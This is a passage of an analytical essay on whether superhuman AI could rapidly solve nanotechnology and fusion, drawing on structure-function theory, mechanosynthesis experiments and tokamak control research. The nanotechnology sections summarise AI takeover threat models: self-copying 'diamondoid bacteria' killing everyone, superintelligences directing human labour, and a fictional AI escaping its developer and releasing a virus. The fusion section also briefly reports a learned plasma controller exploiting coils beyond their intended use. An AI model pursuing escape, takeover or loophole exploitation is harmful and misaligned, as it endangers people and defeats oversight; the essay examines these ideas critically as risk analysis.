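They add a deeper reason for doubt. For many problems, it may be impossible to know how good an approximation can be, or what it will cost, except by finding it and running it. They take this from a part of the theory behind AIXI, Kolmogorov's structure function:

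h(α) = min { log₂|S| : x ∈ S, K(S) ≤ α }

Here x is a string of bits, S is a set of strings that contains x, |S| is the number of strings in S, and K(S) is the length of the shortest program that lists them. The function h(α) gives the number of further bits needed to pick out x exactly, given the best description of at most α bits.

Take a string of 1,000 bits in which every bit appears twice in a row. Suppose also that, unknown to anybody, a program of 200 bits generates the whole string, and no shorter program does much better than exploit the doubling. With round numbers, the function looks like this:

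| Length of description | Best available description | Bits still missing |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Any string of 1,000 bits | 1,000 |
| 30 | Every bit appears twice | 500 |
| 130 | The same, with 100 of the bits copied out | 400 |
| 199 | The same, with 169 of the bits copied out | 331 |
| 200 | The program that generates the string | 0 |

Between 30 and 199 bits, each extra bit of description saves only one bit, which is no better than copying. Someone watching this slow progress would have no warning of the drop at 200 bits. Nikolai Vereshchagin and Paul Vitányi proved in 2004 that the function can take almost any shape its basic constraints permit, and no algorithm can calculate the shape in general. Trying all programs in order of length would eventually find the drop, but there are about 10^60 programs of 200 bits.

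Decades of slow progress on a simulation method don't rule out a much better one, as protein folding showed. But AlphaFold doesn't make a similar drop likely for drug binding or materials. The theorem is also about arbitrary strings, while scientists usually know a lot more about their problem. A chemist who improves a functional can often estimate from a few test molecules how much a new term will help.

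Genewein and colleagues therefore recommend measuring first and using theory as a supplement. Their best example is the scaling law, a curve fitted to the performance of small models and used to predict how well larger models of the same family will do. These predictions have often been accurate, but they sometimes fail. Skala improves steadily as its training data grow, so its developers could fit such a curve for molecular energies. But fitting one requires thousands of problems with known answers, and researchers can't get that many for cancer or fusion.

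## Molecular nanotechnology

Nobody has built a factory that assembles products molecule by molecule, so researchers have no solved example of molecular nanotechnology. AlphaFold, by contrast, learned from over a hundred thousand measured proteins. People judging whether a superhuman AI could build such a factory have to rely on arguments from physics, a few recent experiments and the machinery in living cells.

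### Drexler's proposal

Ordinary chemistry mixes huge numbers of molecules in a liquid or gas and relies on random collisions. In 1981 the engineer Eric Drexler proposed machines that would instead hold reactive molecules and position them so that each new bond forms where the designer wants it. This is called mechanosynthesis, and his 1986 book *Engines of Creation* made the idea famous.

In the later version of the proposal, small devices in a nanofactory would join molecules into parts, and conveyors would carry the parts to larger devices, which would assemble bigger parts until the product was large enough to hold. According to the Nanofactory Collaboration's *What is a Nanofactory?*, the factory might fit on a desk and would need electricity, cooling and a simple fuel such as natural gas or propane to supply carbon. It could also build another factory. The intended products include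 tiny computers and medical robots, and the Collaboration gives the highest priority to medicine, including anti-ageing treatments.

GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* lists the performance Drexler projected in his technical book *Nanosystems* (1992). His devices would position molecules to within about 0.1 nanometres (billionths of a metre), each perform more than a million operations a second, and together build a one-kilogram object in less than three hours. A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10^25 atoms. If each operation adds two atoms, a single device would need about 800 billion years to build the object, so finishing in under three hours would take about 2.5 × 10^15 devices. Nobody could make that many one at a time, but if devices can copy themselves, one device could grow to that number in 52 doublings.

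The physical case for the proposal is fairly good. Heat makes everything at this scale jitter, and for an arm that behaves like a spring, the typical error in position is:

error = √(k_B T / k)

Here T is the temperature in degrees above absolute zero, k_B is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy, and k is the arm's stiffness. An arm with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre has an error of about 0.02 nanometres at room temperature. Neighbouring carbon atoms in diamond are 0.15 nanometres apart, so the arm can easily hit one atom without hitting the next. With a hundredth of that stiffness, the error would be about 0.2 nanometres, and the arm would often hit the wrong atom. Drexler's followers therefore prefer diamond and similarly stiff materials, which they call "diamondoid".

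Waste heat looks manageable too. If every operation wasted as much energy as it takes to break one strong chemical bond, the factory would give off about 2 kilowatts, roughly as much as an electric kettle. Friction would add to that. In some of the best real bearings, which are made from carbon nanotubes, friction appears to be far higher than Drexler assumed.

None of this breaks a known law of physics. Living cells already assemble molecules, and a bacterium can copy itself in about 20 minutes. But the calculations do not establish that suitable reactions exist for every step, and chemists criticized the proposal for this.

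### The argument with Smalley

In 2003 Drexler debated Richard Smalley, who had shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering fullerenes, cage-shaped carbon molecules. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduces their letters. Smalley had written that an assembler would need many "fingers" to control all the atoms in a reaction, and that the fingers would be too fat to fit and too sticky to let go of the atoms.

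Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers, and that enzymes and ribosomes, the cell's protein-building machines, work without them. The atoms in a reacting molecule stay bonded to their neighbours, so the machine only has to bring the molecule to the right place. Smalley then asked where the enzymes would come from. Enzymes work in water, he wrote, and cannot make steel or a silicon crystal. Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes. Conveyors and positioning devices would replace the liquid and prevent side reactions by keeping apart molecules that should not meet.

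In his last letter, Smalley compared this to trying to make a boy and a girl fall in love by pushing them together. He wrote that the molecules would react, but mostly in the wrong way, and that he had seen no convincing argument that more than "a very, very short list" of reactions would work reliably.

Drexler's argument about fingers was stronger than Smalley's. Experiments were needed to determine how long Smalley's list was, and hardly anyone had done them by 2003.

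A committee of the US National Academies reached much the same view three years later. The National Research Council's *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006) accepts that self-assembly, in which parts come together through random motion, can make materials and simple devices. It is not enough for very complex products, because it has no mechanism for correcting errors, and the chance of at least one error grows with the number of parts. Making large objects in Drexler's way would require very few errors, very high speed and almost perfect energy efficiency. The committee knew of technical arguments that all this was attainable, but concluded that nobody could yet predict reliably which reactions, error rates and speeds such systems would achieve. It recommended funding experiments, and the Foresight Institute, which Drexler had co-founded, reported this under the headline *National Academies nanotechnology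 report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing*.

### The attempt on diamond

People had been moving single atoms since 1990, when two researchers at IBM used a scanning tunnelling microscope to spell the company's initials with 35 xenon atoms. The microscope brings a sharp metal tip so close to a surface that a small current flows across the gap, and it maps the surface by measuring that current. But the xenon atoms were only weakly held to the surface, and building anything solid requires making and breaking strong bonds.

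The Nanofactory Collaboration, led by the theorists Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, set out in the early 2000s to build a nanofactory. They planned to place carbon atoms on diamond, then build complex structures, then run many probes in parallel, and finally use those probes to build the factory. They expected to finish the first three steps by 2023 and to have nanofactories on sale by 2030.

titotal (2023), in *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots*, investigated what became of the project. A tool at this scale can hold a piece only by bonding to it. titotal compares placing one to gluing your hand to a brick, gluing the brick to the foundation, and then ripping your hand away. In one of the project's simulations, the tool was supposed to leave a pair of carbon atoms on the diamond. With a germanium tip it failed four times out of five, and with a silicon tip every time. A later simulation had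 the germanium tip succeed every time, which titotal found hard to believe. Two tools that touched would also fuse together.

The physicist Philip Moriarty's team at the University of Nottingham was the only experimental team to join. It spent ten months on diamond and got a few poorly resolved images. Diamond surfaces take a lot of work to prepare, and whenever the tip lost its shape, the team had to move it to a metal sample, restore it and move it back. The team then turned to silicon and managed to flip a tiny mechanical switch. titotal concluded that mechanosynthesis on diamond was "fairly dead", and guessed that nanofactories, if possible at all, were at least 60 years away at the current rate of research.

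### Carbon on silicon

Part of that assessment is now out of date. *Frontiers of Longevity Science*, an announcement on a company scientist's website, reports that the Canadian Bank Note Company acquired Nanofactory Corporation in 2017 and turned it into CBN Nano Technologies. Freitas and Merkle have co-written papers from the company.

In an ordinary scanning tunnelling microscope, nobody knows exactly how the atoms at the end of the tip are arranged, so it is hard to get the same reaction twice. In *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025) reversed this setup by scattering tall, sharp molecules on a silicon surface and using a second piece of silicon, with a flat end, as the probe. Each molecule acts as a tip that maps the probe's flat end, and the researchers build on that end. The molecules all have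 the same structure, so the researchers know how the tip's atoms are arranged. In their first demonstration, they removed a chosen hydrogen atom from the probe in 27 of 28 trials.

In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) used the same molecules to add carbon. Each molecule is a small diamond-like cage on three legs, with a germanium atom at the top that holds a pair of carbon atoms under a protective cap of iodine. The researchers first remove two hydrogen atoms from the building site, which leaves two reactive spots. They remove the iodine with a voltage, line the molecule up with the site and turn the voltage off. Then they bring the two surfaces together, going 50 trillionths of a metre deeper on each attempt, until the carbon bonds to the silicon. When they pull the surfaces apart,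 the bond to germanium breaks and the carbon stays on the silicon.

In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) tried the molecule on silicon without the protective layer of hydrogen. The molecule placed carbon only about half the time and often pulled out a silicon atom instead. They then built a similar molecule that holds its carbon more tightly, to remove silicon on purpose.

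| Operation | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one hydrogen atom | 27 of 28 | 96% |
| Place a carbon pair on prepared silicon | 184 of 197 | 93% |
| Place a second pair beside the first | 71 of 73 | 97% |
| Extend one of the pairs to a chain of four atoms | 45 of 49 | 92% |
| Extend the other pair in the same way | 27 of 32 | 84% |
| Place a carbon pair on bare silicon | 107 of 197 | 54% |
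| Remove a silicon atom with the redesigned molecule | 163 of 163 | 100% |

On prepared silicon, pushing two molecules together gives the intended product more than 90% of the time, so Smalley was wrong about this reaction. He may still be right about the list, which so far contains only the few operations in the table.

The structures are also very small. The largest carbon pattern shown by Cowie and colleagues is an X of nine pairs, or 18 atoms. At the rates in the table, the four carbon steps on prepared silicon all succeed about 70 per cent of the time. A run of 100 placements at 93 per cent each would be free of errors about once in a thousand attempts, and a structure of a million atoms would take half a million placements. Correcting mistakes would help a great deal, and Blue and colleagues took a first step by removing a stray silicon atom. Their 163 successes in a row are still consistent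 with a failure rate of 1 or 2 per cent.

The papers report success rates but not speeds. The procedure must be slow, because the researchers take a new image after every attempt. If a placement takes ten minutes, Drexler's projected device would be 600 million times faster. Each molecule also delivers only one pair, so the researchers then have to move to a fresh molecule. They placed the carbon at 4 degrees above absolute zero in an extreme vacuum, although removing silicon also worked at 77 degrees. The researchers all work or have worked for the company, which hopes to sell the technology and keeps the underlying data private.

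### Tools to build the tools

In Drexler's path to a nanofactory, self-assembled molecules would first form simple machines in a liquid. Those machines would give some control over where reactions happen, and each generation would use this control to build stiffer and more precise successors, until the machines no longer needed the liquid. Early machine builders also had to work in stages. To cut an accurate screw, they needed a lathe that already had one, so they improved screws and lathes in turn.

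Chemists and biologists already have a lot to work with for the first stage. They can fold DNA into boxes, flasks and other shapes, and one team used a robot made of DNA against tumours in mice. Others have put a chemical switch on a protein motor, so that adding zinc stops it and removing the zinc starts it again. A British team built a molecular arm that picks up a cargo molecule and puts it down elsewhere when the acidity of the solution changes. None of these machines has yet built a better machine, and some are very slow. Nanocars, which are molecules with four wheels, have reached 300 nanometres an hour and would take about eight years to cross a finger at that speed.

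Nobody knows how to get from soft machines in water to stiff ones in a vacuum. titotal doubts that a "wiggly biologically based bot" would hold a tool better than a computer-controlled microscope, and the formula for jitter supports this doubt. The microscope is precise from the start, but somebody would have to turn one room-sized instrument into trillions of tiny ones.

Molecular nanotechnology is the hardest test of the inference that an intelligent agent would solve these problems, because an AI would have to predict the behavior of several generations of unbuilt machines, each built using the previous one, with no data on any of them. Mistakes in one generation would also carry over into the next.

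However, the recent progress partly supports the inference. The scanning tunnelling microscope dates from 1981, and researchers have long known how to clean silicon by heating it. Turning the microscope round mainly required a new idea, which a cleverer researcher might have had decades earlier. But that researcher would still have had to make the molecules and run hundreds of trials to find out how often they worked.

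### Proteins by post

In the best-known scenario, which Kelly quotes in The Technium, an AI gets through all these generations in days. It orders proteins from laboratories, and they assemble themselves into a simple device. The AI controls this device with sound and uses it to build more advanced nanotechnology. Yudkowsky developed the idea into an account of how an AI could destroy humanity. In 2022 he described "diamondoid bacteria", tiny self-copying machines that would spread through the atmosphere, enter people's blood and strike everyone at once. He has been too optimistic about this technology before, guessing in 1999 that it would arrive by 2010.

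The first step of the scenario looks much more realistic than it did when Kelly mocked it in 2008. Computers now predict the shapes of most natural proteins well and have become good at designing new ones. In 2022 a leading group working on binders, proteins that stick to a chosen target, still had to test many thousands of designs per target, and fewer than 1 per cent worked. In August 2025 Martin Pacesa and colleagues published BindCraft, a program that adjusts a protein's sequence until AlphaFold predicts that it will stick to the target. Between 10 and 100 per cent of the designs they tested worked, depending on the target.

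This saves many experiments. A laboratory that tests 20 designs has about a 10 per cent chance of finding at least one that works if the success rate is half a per cent, and an 88 per cent chance if the success rate is 10 per cent.

A binder only has to stick, though, while a machine needs parts that move and work together. If each of ten parts has an even chance of working, an AI that orders the whole machine untested will get a working one about once in a thousand tries. Testing each part separately would take only about twenty orders, but people or robots would have to do the tests, and the AI would have to wait for the results. If ten generations of machines each took ten week-long rounds of design and testing, the project would take almost two years, which is very fast but much longer than two days.

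Yudkowsky's supporters reply, correctly, that living cells prove molecular machines are possible, and that evolution, which works by small blind changes, cannot have found the best ones. But cells are soft machines that work in water, so they are good evidence that an AI could design something like a better bacterium and much weaker evidence that it could design a dry factory made of diamond.

### Whether simulation could replace the laboratory

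Some people who are trying to build such machines think the work will take years in the laboratory and that no amount of simulation can shorten it. They point out that simulations that need less computing power model van der Waals forces badly. Most moving parts at this scale would depend on these forces, which are weak attractions between molecules that are not bonded. Reactions that looked sound in such simulations have also failed in practice. Published experiments are often unreliable too, and an AI that could not run its own would have trouble telling which to trust.

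The results on silicon support a more moderate view. Blue and colleagues calculated that the original molecule's carbon-germanium bond is only 0.7 kilocalories per mole stronger than the new carbon-silicon bond. This is less than the error of even a very good calculation, so they could not predict which bond would break. Experiments by Cowie and colleagues were needed to show that the germanium bond usually broke on prepared silicon. In the redesigned molecule, a carbon atom replaces the germanium, and the calculated difference is about 7 kilocalories per mole. Blue and colleagues expected this molecule to remove silicon instead of leaving carbon behind, and it did so every time.

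Simulation can therefore save laboratory work when one outcome is clearly favoured, and a clever designer would look for such cases. It is much less useful when the outcomes are almost equally favoured. A better method of calculation would resolve more of these cases, but somebody would have to check it against experiments on similar surfaces.

### A million superintelligences

The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo replied to titotal that the record of human research is beside the point. He was asking whether a million superintelligences could build a nanofactory in a few years, with an obedient nation of people to do the physical work. Nobody knows how much more research is needed, so he spread his estimate over many orders of magnitude. A million superintelligences would do far more research than humanity has done so far, which might be enough. He put the chance of "some sort of super powerful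 nanofactory-like thing" at about 50 per cent, and the chance that it would be made of diamondoid at 5 per cent.

This is a sensible way to reason about an unknown quantity, but the result depends on which kind of research is scarce. Suppose the job needs at least as many experiments as people have done so far and at most ten billion times as many, with each of the ten factors of ten in that range equally likely. An AI that could do ten thousand times as many experiments as people have done would then have a 40 per cent chance of success. If laboratories, equipment and waiting times limited it to ten times as many, the chance would be 10 per cent, however fast it could think.

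titotal expected experiments to be the bottleneck. An AI that relied on people in a laboratory would have to work at their pace, and building an automated laboratory would itself take people, probably for more than a few years. Kokotajlo thought such a laboratory might take less than a year, and a few years at most. They also disagreed about whether a diamondoid factory that copies itself is possible even in principle. Kokotajlo put the chance at about 80 per cent, and titotal at no more than 10 per cent. With any material allowed, both were at least 95 per cent confident that something self-copying and more impressive than bacteria could exist. Both described their numbers as guesses, and they made them before anyone had placed carbon on silicon in this way. The new results make the first step look easier but provide little information about the later ones.

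### Whether arguments about catastrophe need nanotechnology

Kruel argued in *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk* that the absence of advanced nanotechnology would be "an immense blow" to the case for AI risk. Without such nanotechnology, an AI would need the whole world economy to make its chips and would have to rely on people for many tasks. It would have to acquire resources slowly, and people would become suspicious.

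This is a good objection to an overnight takeover, but it is less convincing against a slower one, because people are already handing a lot of work to AI systems. An AI that ran much of the economy with its owners' approval would not need to hide a factory from them. Kokotajlo similarly said that if nanotechnology took ten years or more, the superintelligences would probably have better ways of taking over. In the LessWrong discussion of *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots*, titotal also said that the post was about one proposed method and was not an attempt to refute AI risk as a whole.

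Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, no longer rest the argument on that method. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that nobody can foresee how a superintelligence would win, just as a beginner can be sure of losing to a strong chess program without being able to predict its moves. They illustrate the danger with a story about an AI called Sable, which escapes from its developer, acquires money and human helpers, and releases an engineered virus. Sable relies on biology and human industry long before it has anything like Drexler's machines. They still expect a superintelligence to surpass biology eventually, but most of their argument would hold even if Drexler's factories were impossible.

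## Fusion power

Fusion researchers trust their basic equations, have decades of measurements, and have machines that already fuse atomic nuclei. The designers of nanofactories lack these advantages. If any of the three problems could be solved mostly by thinking, it would probably be fusion.

### What a reactor must do

The easiest fuel to fuse is a mixture of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. When a deuterium nucleus and a tritium nucleus merge, they produce a helium nucleus and a neutron, which fly apart at great speed. But both fuel nuclei are positively charged, so they repel each other, and most collisions only deflect them. Wurzel explains in *Plasma physics progress towards fusion energy* (2026) that the usual solution is to heat the fuel until it becomes a plasma, a gas of bare nuclei and free electrons, in which many collisions are fast enough to overcome the repulsion.

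The neutron carries 80 per cent of the energy. It has no charge, so it travels straight out of the plasma, and a power plant would use its energy to make steam. The helium nucleus carries the other 20 per cent and passes it to the plasma through collisions. If this heating alone keeps the plasma hot, the plasma has ignited.

Ignition depends on the temperature T, the density n (the number of fuel nuclei per cubic metre) and the energy confinement time τ, which is how long the plasma would take to lose all its heat at its present rate of loss. A cubic metre of plasma holds 3nT of heat, so it loses 3nT/τ per second. In an equal mixture of deuterium and tritium, the helium nuclei supply n²⟨σv⟩E/4 per second, where E is the energy of one helium nucleus and ⟨σv⟩ measures how readily the fuel fuses at that temperature. The heating must at least match the loss, which gives:

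n × T × τ ≥ 12 T² / (⟨σv⟩ × E)

The left-hand side is the triple product. At 170 million degrees, or 15 keV in the units physicists use, it has to reach about 3 × 10^21 keV seconds per cubic metre, or somewhat more if heat lost through X-rays is counted. A tokamak, a ring-shaped vessel in which magnets hold the plasma off the walls, might contain 10^20 nuclei per cubic metre, about 250,000 times thinner than air. At that density, it would need a confinement time of two seconds. Laser fusion compresses the fuel until it is far denser than lead, so it needs only about a ten-billionth of a second.

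Density and time can be traded against each other, but not against temperature. The MagLIF experiment at Sandia National Laboratories reached a triple product above 10^21, but at only 2.6 keV, which is much too cold for the energy gain that this figure would otherwise suggest (Wurzel and Hsu, 2025, *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*).

A plasma can also produce useful energy without igniting, if heaters keep it hot. The gain, Q, is the fusion energy divided by the heating energy. At Q = 10, the helium nuclei supply two-thirds of the plasma's heat, so the plasma needs about two-thirds of the triple product required for ignition. At Q = 1, it needs about a sixth.

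### Three things people mean by solving fusion

The weakest meaning of solving fusion is getting more energy out of the fuel than went in (Q > 1). Only the National Ignition Facility (NIF) in California has done this, first in December 2022. It fires 192 laser beams into a small metal can with a fuel capsule inside. NIF's best result, on 7 April 2025, was 8.6 megajoules of fusion energy from 2.08 megajoules of laser light, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026), which runs the facility.

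No magnetic machine has reached Q = 1. The Joint European Torus in Britain came closest, with about 0.67 in 1997. In 2023 it released 69 megajoules in one shot, far more than NIF, but at a gain of only 0.37. SPARC, a tokamak that Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS) is building in Massachusetts, is the most likely to pass 1 next. In August 2026 CFS's chief executive, Bob Mumgaard, called SPARC "about 80% complete" (Trabish, 2026, *Commonwealth Fusion Systems aims to complete demonstration reactor with $1B funding round*). CFS says SPARC will start operating "in coming months" and is designed to exceed Q = 10 (Shankland, 2026, *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy*).

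Net electricity is much harder, and nobody has produced any. NIF's lasers draw about 300 megajoules of electricity per shot, according to AIP's *National Ignition Facility Achieves Long-Sought Fusion Goal*. A turbine that turned 40 per cent of the record shot's heat into electricity would return 3.4 megajoules, or about 1 per cent. The comparison is a little unfair, because NIF's builders never meant it to be efficient. In a tokamak whose heaters are 50 per cent efficient, putting one unit of heat into the plasma takes two units of electricity. With the same turbine, the gain has to exceed 4 just to run the heaters, and the plant also needs power for its pumps and for cooling its magnets. SPARC will not generate electricity, but CFS plans to do so with ARC, a 400-megawatt plant in Virginia that it expects to connect to the grid in the early 2030s, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

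Fusion would meet the definition of a solution given at the start only if it supplied electricity at a competitive price. There is almost no evidence on whether it can, because nobody has built a plant. Investors are hopeful. World Nuclear News' *Commonwealth Fusion Systems raises a further USD1 billion* (2026) describes the largest funding round for any fusion company since 2021. The price will depend heavily on how much of the time a plant runs. Suppose repaying the cost of a 400-megawatt plant takes $300 million a year. The repayments add $95 to the cost of each megawatt-hour if the plant runs 90 per cent of the time, and $171 if repairs keep it idle half the time.

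### Known physics and twelve hours of data

Fusion experiments give a learner unusually good feedback. A tokamak shot lasts seconds, the instruments take thousands of readings, and researchers can measure how much fuel has fused by counting neutrons. Simulators can also produce practice data, although the simulated plasmas are only partly realistic.

Predictions based on known physics can still be badly wrong. At an event in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Science Fair Series* (2026), Livermore's director, Kim Budil, recalled that the physicist John Nuckolls had predicted six decades ago that about 1,000 joules of laser energy would be enough. NIF needed two million. Nuckolls had a pencil and a one-dimensional simulation, so a better computer would have caught some of the error, but the laboratory also learned from successive lasers about plasma behavior that its models had left out.

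Fusion researchers have decades of measurements, but less data than that suggests. *IGNITE Tokamak World Model Architecture* (2026) presents a model trained on over a decade of experiments, whose more than 8,000 shots total about 12 hours. Laser fusion has even less data because its big machines fire rarely. Both kinds of fusion still have far more data than anyone has for a nanofactory.

### What remains

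*Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2021) describes the triple product as one of many equally important factors in whether a fusion scheme becomes commercial.

| Obstacle | What mainly sets the pace |
|---|---|
| Turbulence | Computation, then experiments on self-heated plasmas |
| Sudden loss of confinement | Thinking about control, then experiment |
| Neutron damage to materials | Experiment |
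| Breeding tritium | Experiment and construction |
| Manufacture | Construction |
| Licensing | Test evidence and official procedure |

Turbulence carries heat out of the plasma, so it largely determines the confinement time. Solving the known equations for a whole reactor takes enormous amounts of computing, but theory can still make progress. In 1982 researchers discovered that a plasma with enough heating suddenly switches to a calmer state, called H-mode, that holds its heat better. Nobody could reliably calculate how much heating that takes until physicists in Lausanne published a model in 2026, according to Lee's *Physicists Finally Solve a 40-Year-Old Mystery About Fusion Plasma* (2026). A cleverer theorist might well have found the model earlier. However, no tokamak has yet held a plasma that gets most of its heat from fusion, and the turbulence in such a plasma may differ from any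 recorded so far.

A tokamak plasma can also collapse within milliseconds and dump its energy on the wall. If a plant ran 30 pulses a day and 1 per cent of them ended this way, it would suffer about 110 collapses a year. A controller could learn to prevent collapses, but it cannot safely learn by causing hundreds of them in a full-sized plant.

Fusion neutrons knock atoms in the reactor wall out of place and create helium bubbles that make steel brittle. Fission reactors are poorly suited to testing this damage because most of their neutrons have much less energy than fusion neutrons. Spain is building a dedicated neutron source, IFMIF-DONES, near Granada. Testing a wall for five years of use takes five years at the plant's neutron flux. With four times the flux, it would take 15 months, if the faster damage is equivalent.

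Tritium decays with a half-life of about 12 years and hardly exists in nature. A plant with 1,000 megawatts of fusion power, roughly what 400 megawatts of electricity requires, would burn about 56 kilograms in a year of continuous running. The world's civilian stock is perhaps half that. The plant must therefore breed its own tritium by surrounding the plasma with lithium, which turns into tritium and helium when it absorbs a neutron. Each fusion uses one tritium nucleus and releases one neutron, and some neutrons escape, so designers add beryllium or lead to multiply them. Computers can calculate the neutrons' paths quite well, but experiments are needed to find out how much tritium a plant can recover and how much stays stuck in the pipes. Nobody has run a full-scale breeding system. Commonwealth Fusion Systems' *CFS named first international partner in UKAEA's LIBRTI programme* (2026)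 announces that the company has joined a British programme on tritium breeding.

NIF's record shows how much manufacture matters. An earlier shot had produced 5 megajoules with the same target design. The later shot produced 8.6, over 70 per cent more, which Livermore attributes to a better-made target and better delivery of the laser light. *National Ignition Facility Update* (Brunton, 2026) also describes debris that damages the optics. Engineers understand the damage and have demonstrated fixes, but delayed funding held up the repairs. In early 2026 NIF was running its laser at no more than 1.9 megajoules while staff refurbished the worst 32 beamlines.

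Licensing may be the easiest item on the list, at least in the United States. In 2023 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission decided to regulate fusion machines more like particle accelerators than like fission reactors. An AI could write most of an application, but the application would also need test results.

### What AI has done so far

In the best-known result, from 2022, DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center trained a neural network by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) to control the magnets of a simulated tokamak. The network then held real plasmas in several shapes in TCV, a tokamak in Lausanne. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that in an early success, the network kept the plasma stable partly by using coils meant for another purpose, which strained the machine. Nothing in its training had ruled this out, so the researchers removed its control of those coils and retrained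 it.

In 2024 a team at DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego, applied the method to tearing instabilities, in which magnetic field lines break and rejoin, letting heat escape. One network estimated the risk up to 300 milliseconds ahead, and another adjusted the heating and the plasma's shape to keep the risk low.

Newer work tries to control more of the plasma at once. In *Dynamics-Informed Adaptive Offline RL for Real-Time Tokamak Plasma Control*, Sonker, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained networks on about 16,000 past DIII-D shots to predict how a plasma would evolve. They then used these networks as a simulator to train a controller, because practising on the real machine would be too dangerous and expensive. The controller receives a summary of the plasma's recent history, since two plasmas can look alike at one moment and develop differently. Another network simulates the noisier readings available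 during a live shot.

The researchers tried the controller in two real shots. Its typical error in matching a target rotation speed for each part of the plasma was 20 per cent of the average target. For electron temperature, the error was 52 per cent, and the plasma stayed too hot. The researchers present these shots as demonstrations, not statistical evidence, and say that time on DIII-D is hard to get. The wait for experiments therefore also limits research on automating them.

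Adishchev, Nurgaliev and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development*, trained one controller to start up EAST, a Chinese tokamak, for a wide range of targets. Engineers currently retune a controller for each plan they want to simulate. In 1,024 simulated start-ups, the plasma detached from the wall and took the required form in 86 per cent of cases, and kept it to the end in 58 per cent. Most failures were at high currents that may be unreachable without extra heating. Nobody has tried this controller on the real EAST.

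DeepMind's largest current project is with CFS. Google DeepMind's *Bringing AI to the next generation of fusion energy* (2025) describes TORAX, a fast simulator that combines physics equations with learned components. CFS uses it to plan SPARC's pulses and can simulate millions of them before the machine starts. Reinforcement learning and AlphaEvolve search these simulations for settings that give the most fusion power within the machine's limits, and for ways to sweep the exhaust heat along the wall so that no spot gets too hot. A CFS manager says TORAX has saved "countless hours" of setting up simulations. No one will know how well the settings work until SPARC runs.

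Specialised systems did nearly all the control work. A controller has to react within milliseconds, and the one for EAST is a neural network with only two layers of 256 units. A large language model would be far too slow for this job, though it could help write and train such a network.

General models are starting to help design stellarators, relatives of the tokamak that confine the plasma with twisted magnets. Stellarators avoid the large plasma current that causes a tokamak's worst collapses, but their shape is very hard to optimise. In *Agentic Stage-One Stellarator Optimization*, Zhang, Meng and Xu (2026) let GPT-5.6, a general language model, choose what a conventional optimiser should try next. Of 23 starting designs, 5 met all the requirements at first and 19 did after eight rounds. The work covers only the shape of the plasma, not the coils that would produce it. It also did not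 compare the language model with a simple fixed rule, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the model. Specialised models may soon do more of this work too. In *Generative modeling for fusion*, Padidar, Huang and colleagues (2026) published simulations of 180,000 stellarator plasmas for training them.

General models can also answer many questions about fusion physics. *Assessing Language Models for Scientific Applications* (Radha, Meyerhofer and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on 250 expert questions about laser fusion. Extra training on 1.3 million scientific documents and about a million worked answers raised one model's score by 10.7 percentage points, but the leading general models still scored highest. Even they made critical physics errors, especially in numerical calculations. The models tested included Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4, and the best models of December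 2026 would probably do better.

### How much time a perfect design would save

CFS left the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2018, proved its main type of magnet in 2021, and in late 2025 expected to have SPARC fully turned on in late 2026 or early 2027, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind partners with fusion startup* (2025). The table is based on CFS's schedule and assumes that SPARC starts in early 2027 and ARC reaches the grid in 2033. The last two columns are rough guesses at how long each stage would have taken if a superhuman designer had given CFS flawless plans in 2018.

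| Stage | Years on CFS's schedule | Perfect design, SPARC still built | Perfect design, SPARC skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design SPARC and prove the magnet | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Build SPARC | 5.5 | 5 | 0 |
| Test SPARC, then license, build and connect ARC | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 14.5 | 11 | 6 |

If CFS still had to build SPARC, perfect plans would save three and a half years, about a quarter of the total. Skipping SPARC would save eight and a half years, but investors would have to pay for a kind of power plant that nobody had ever run. CFS raised its $1.8 billion in 2021 only after the magnet had worked.

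Five years for construction seems plausible even for a builder with perfect plans, since NIF's next upgrade will take about six. The upgrade will raise the laser energy from 2.2 to 2.6 megajoules. Brunton describes the changes as modest, with existing designs and established suppliers, so there is very little design work left for an AI to speed up. Funding began in 2026, and the upgraded laser should start work in 2032 if the funding continues.

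If a perfect design for a power plant arrived today, the plant would therefore reach the grid in about 2032, around the time CFS hopes to connect ARC. Its main advantage over ARC would be that it was sure to work. If ARC disappoints and the industry needs two more generations of plants, at six years each, getting the first one right would save 12 years. Kelly was right that thinking will not produce working fusion in a day, but saving 12 years would be a huge gain.

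### Smaller machines

The best objection to this estimate is that it assumes a fixed machine size. A better designer might find a reactor that is smaller and quicker to build, as has already happened once in fusion. The pressure a magnetic field can hold rises with the square of its strength, and the fusion power per cubic metre rises roughly with the square of the pressure, so doubling the field gives about 16 times the power from the same volume.

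ITER, the international tokamak under construction in France, has a field of 5.3 tesla and a plasma of about 830 cubic metres. SPARC's magnets can reach 12.2 tesla, and its plasma takes up about 20 cubic metres. Both are meant to reach a gain of about 10. Workers began building ITER in 2010, and it is due to start burning deuterium and tritium in 2039. SPARC will have taken less than six years to build. If another idea of this kind cut construction to two years, a plant could be ready about three years after its design. Developers could also try several designs and learn from the failures.

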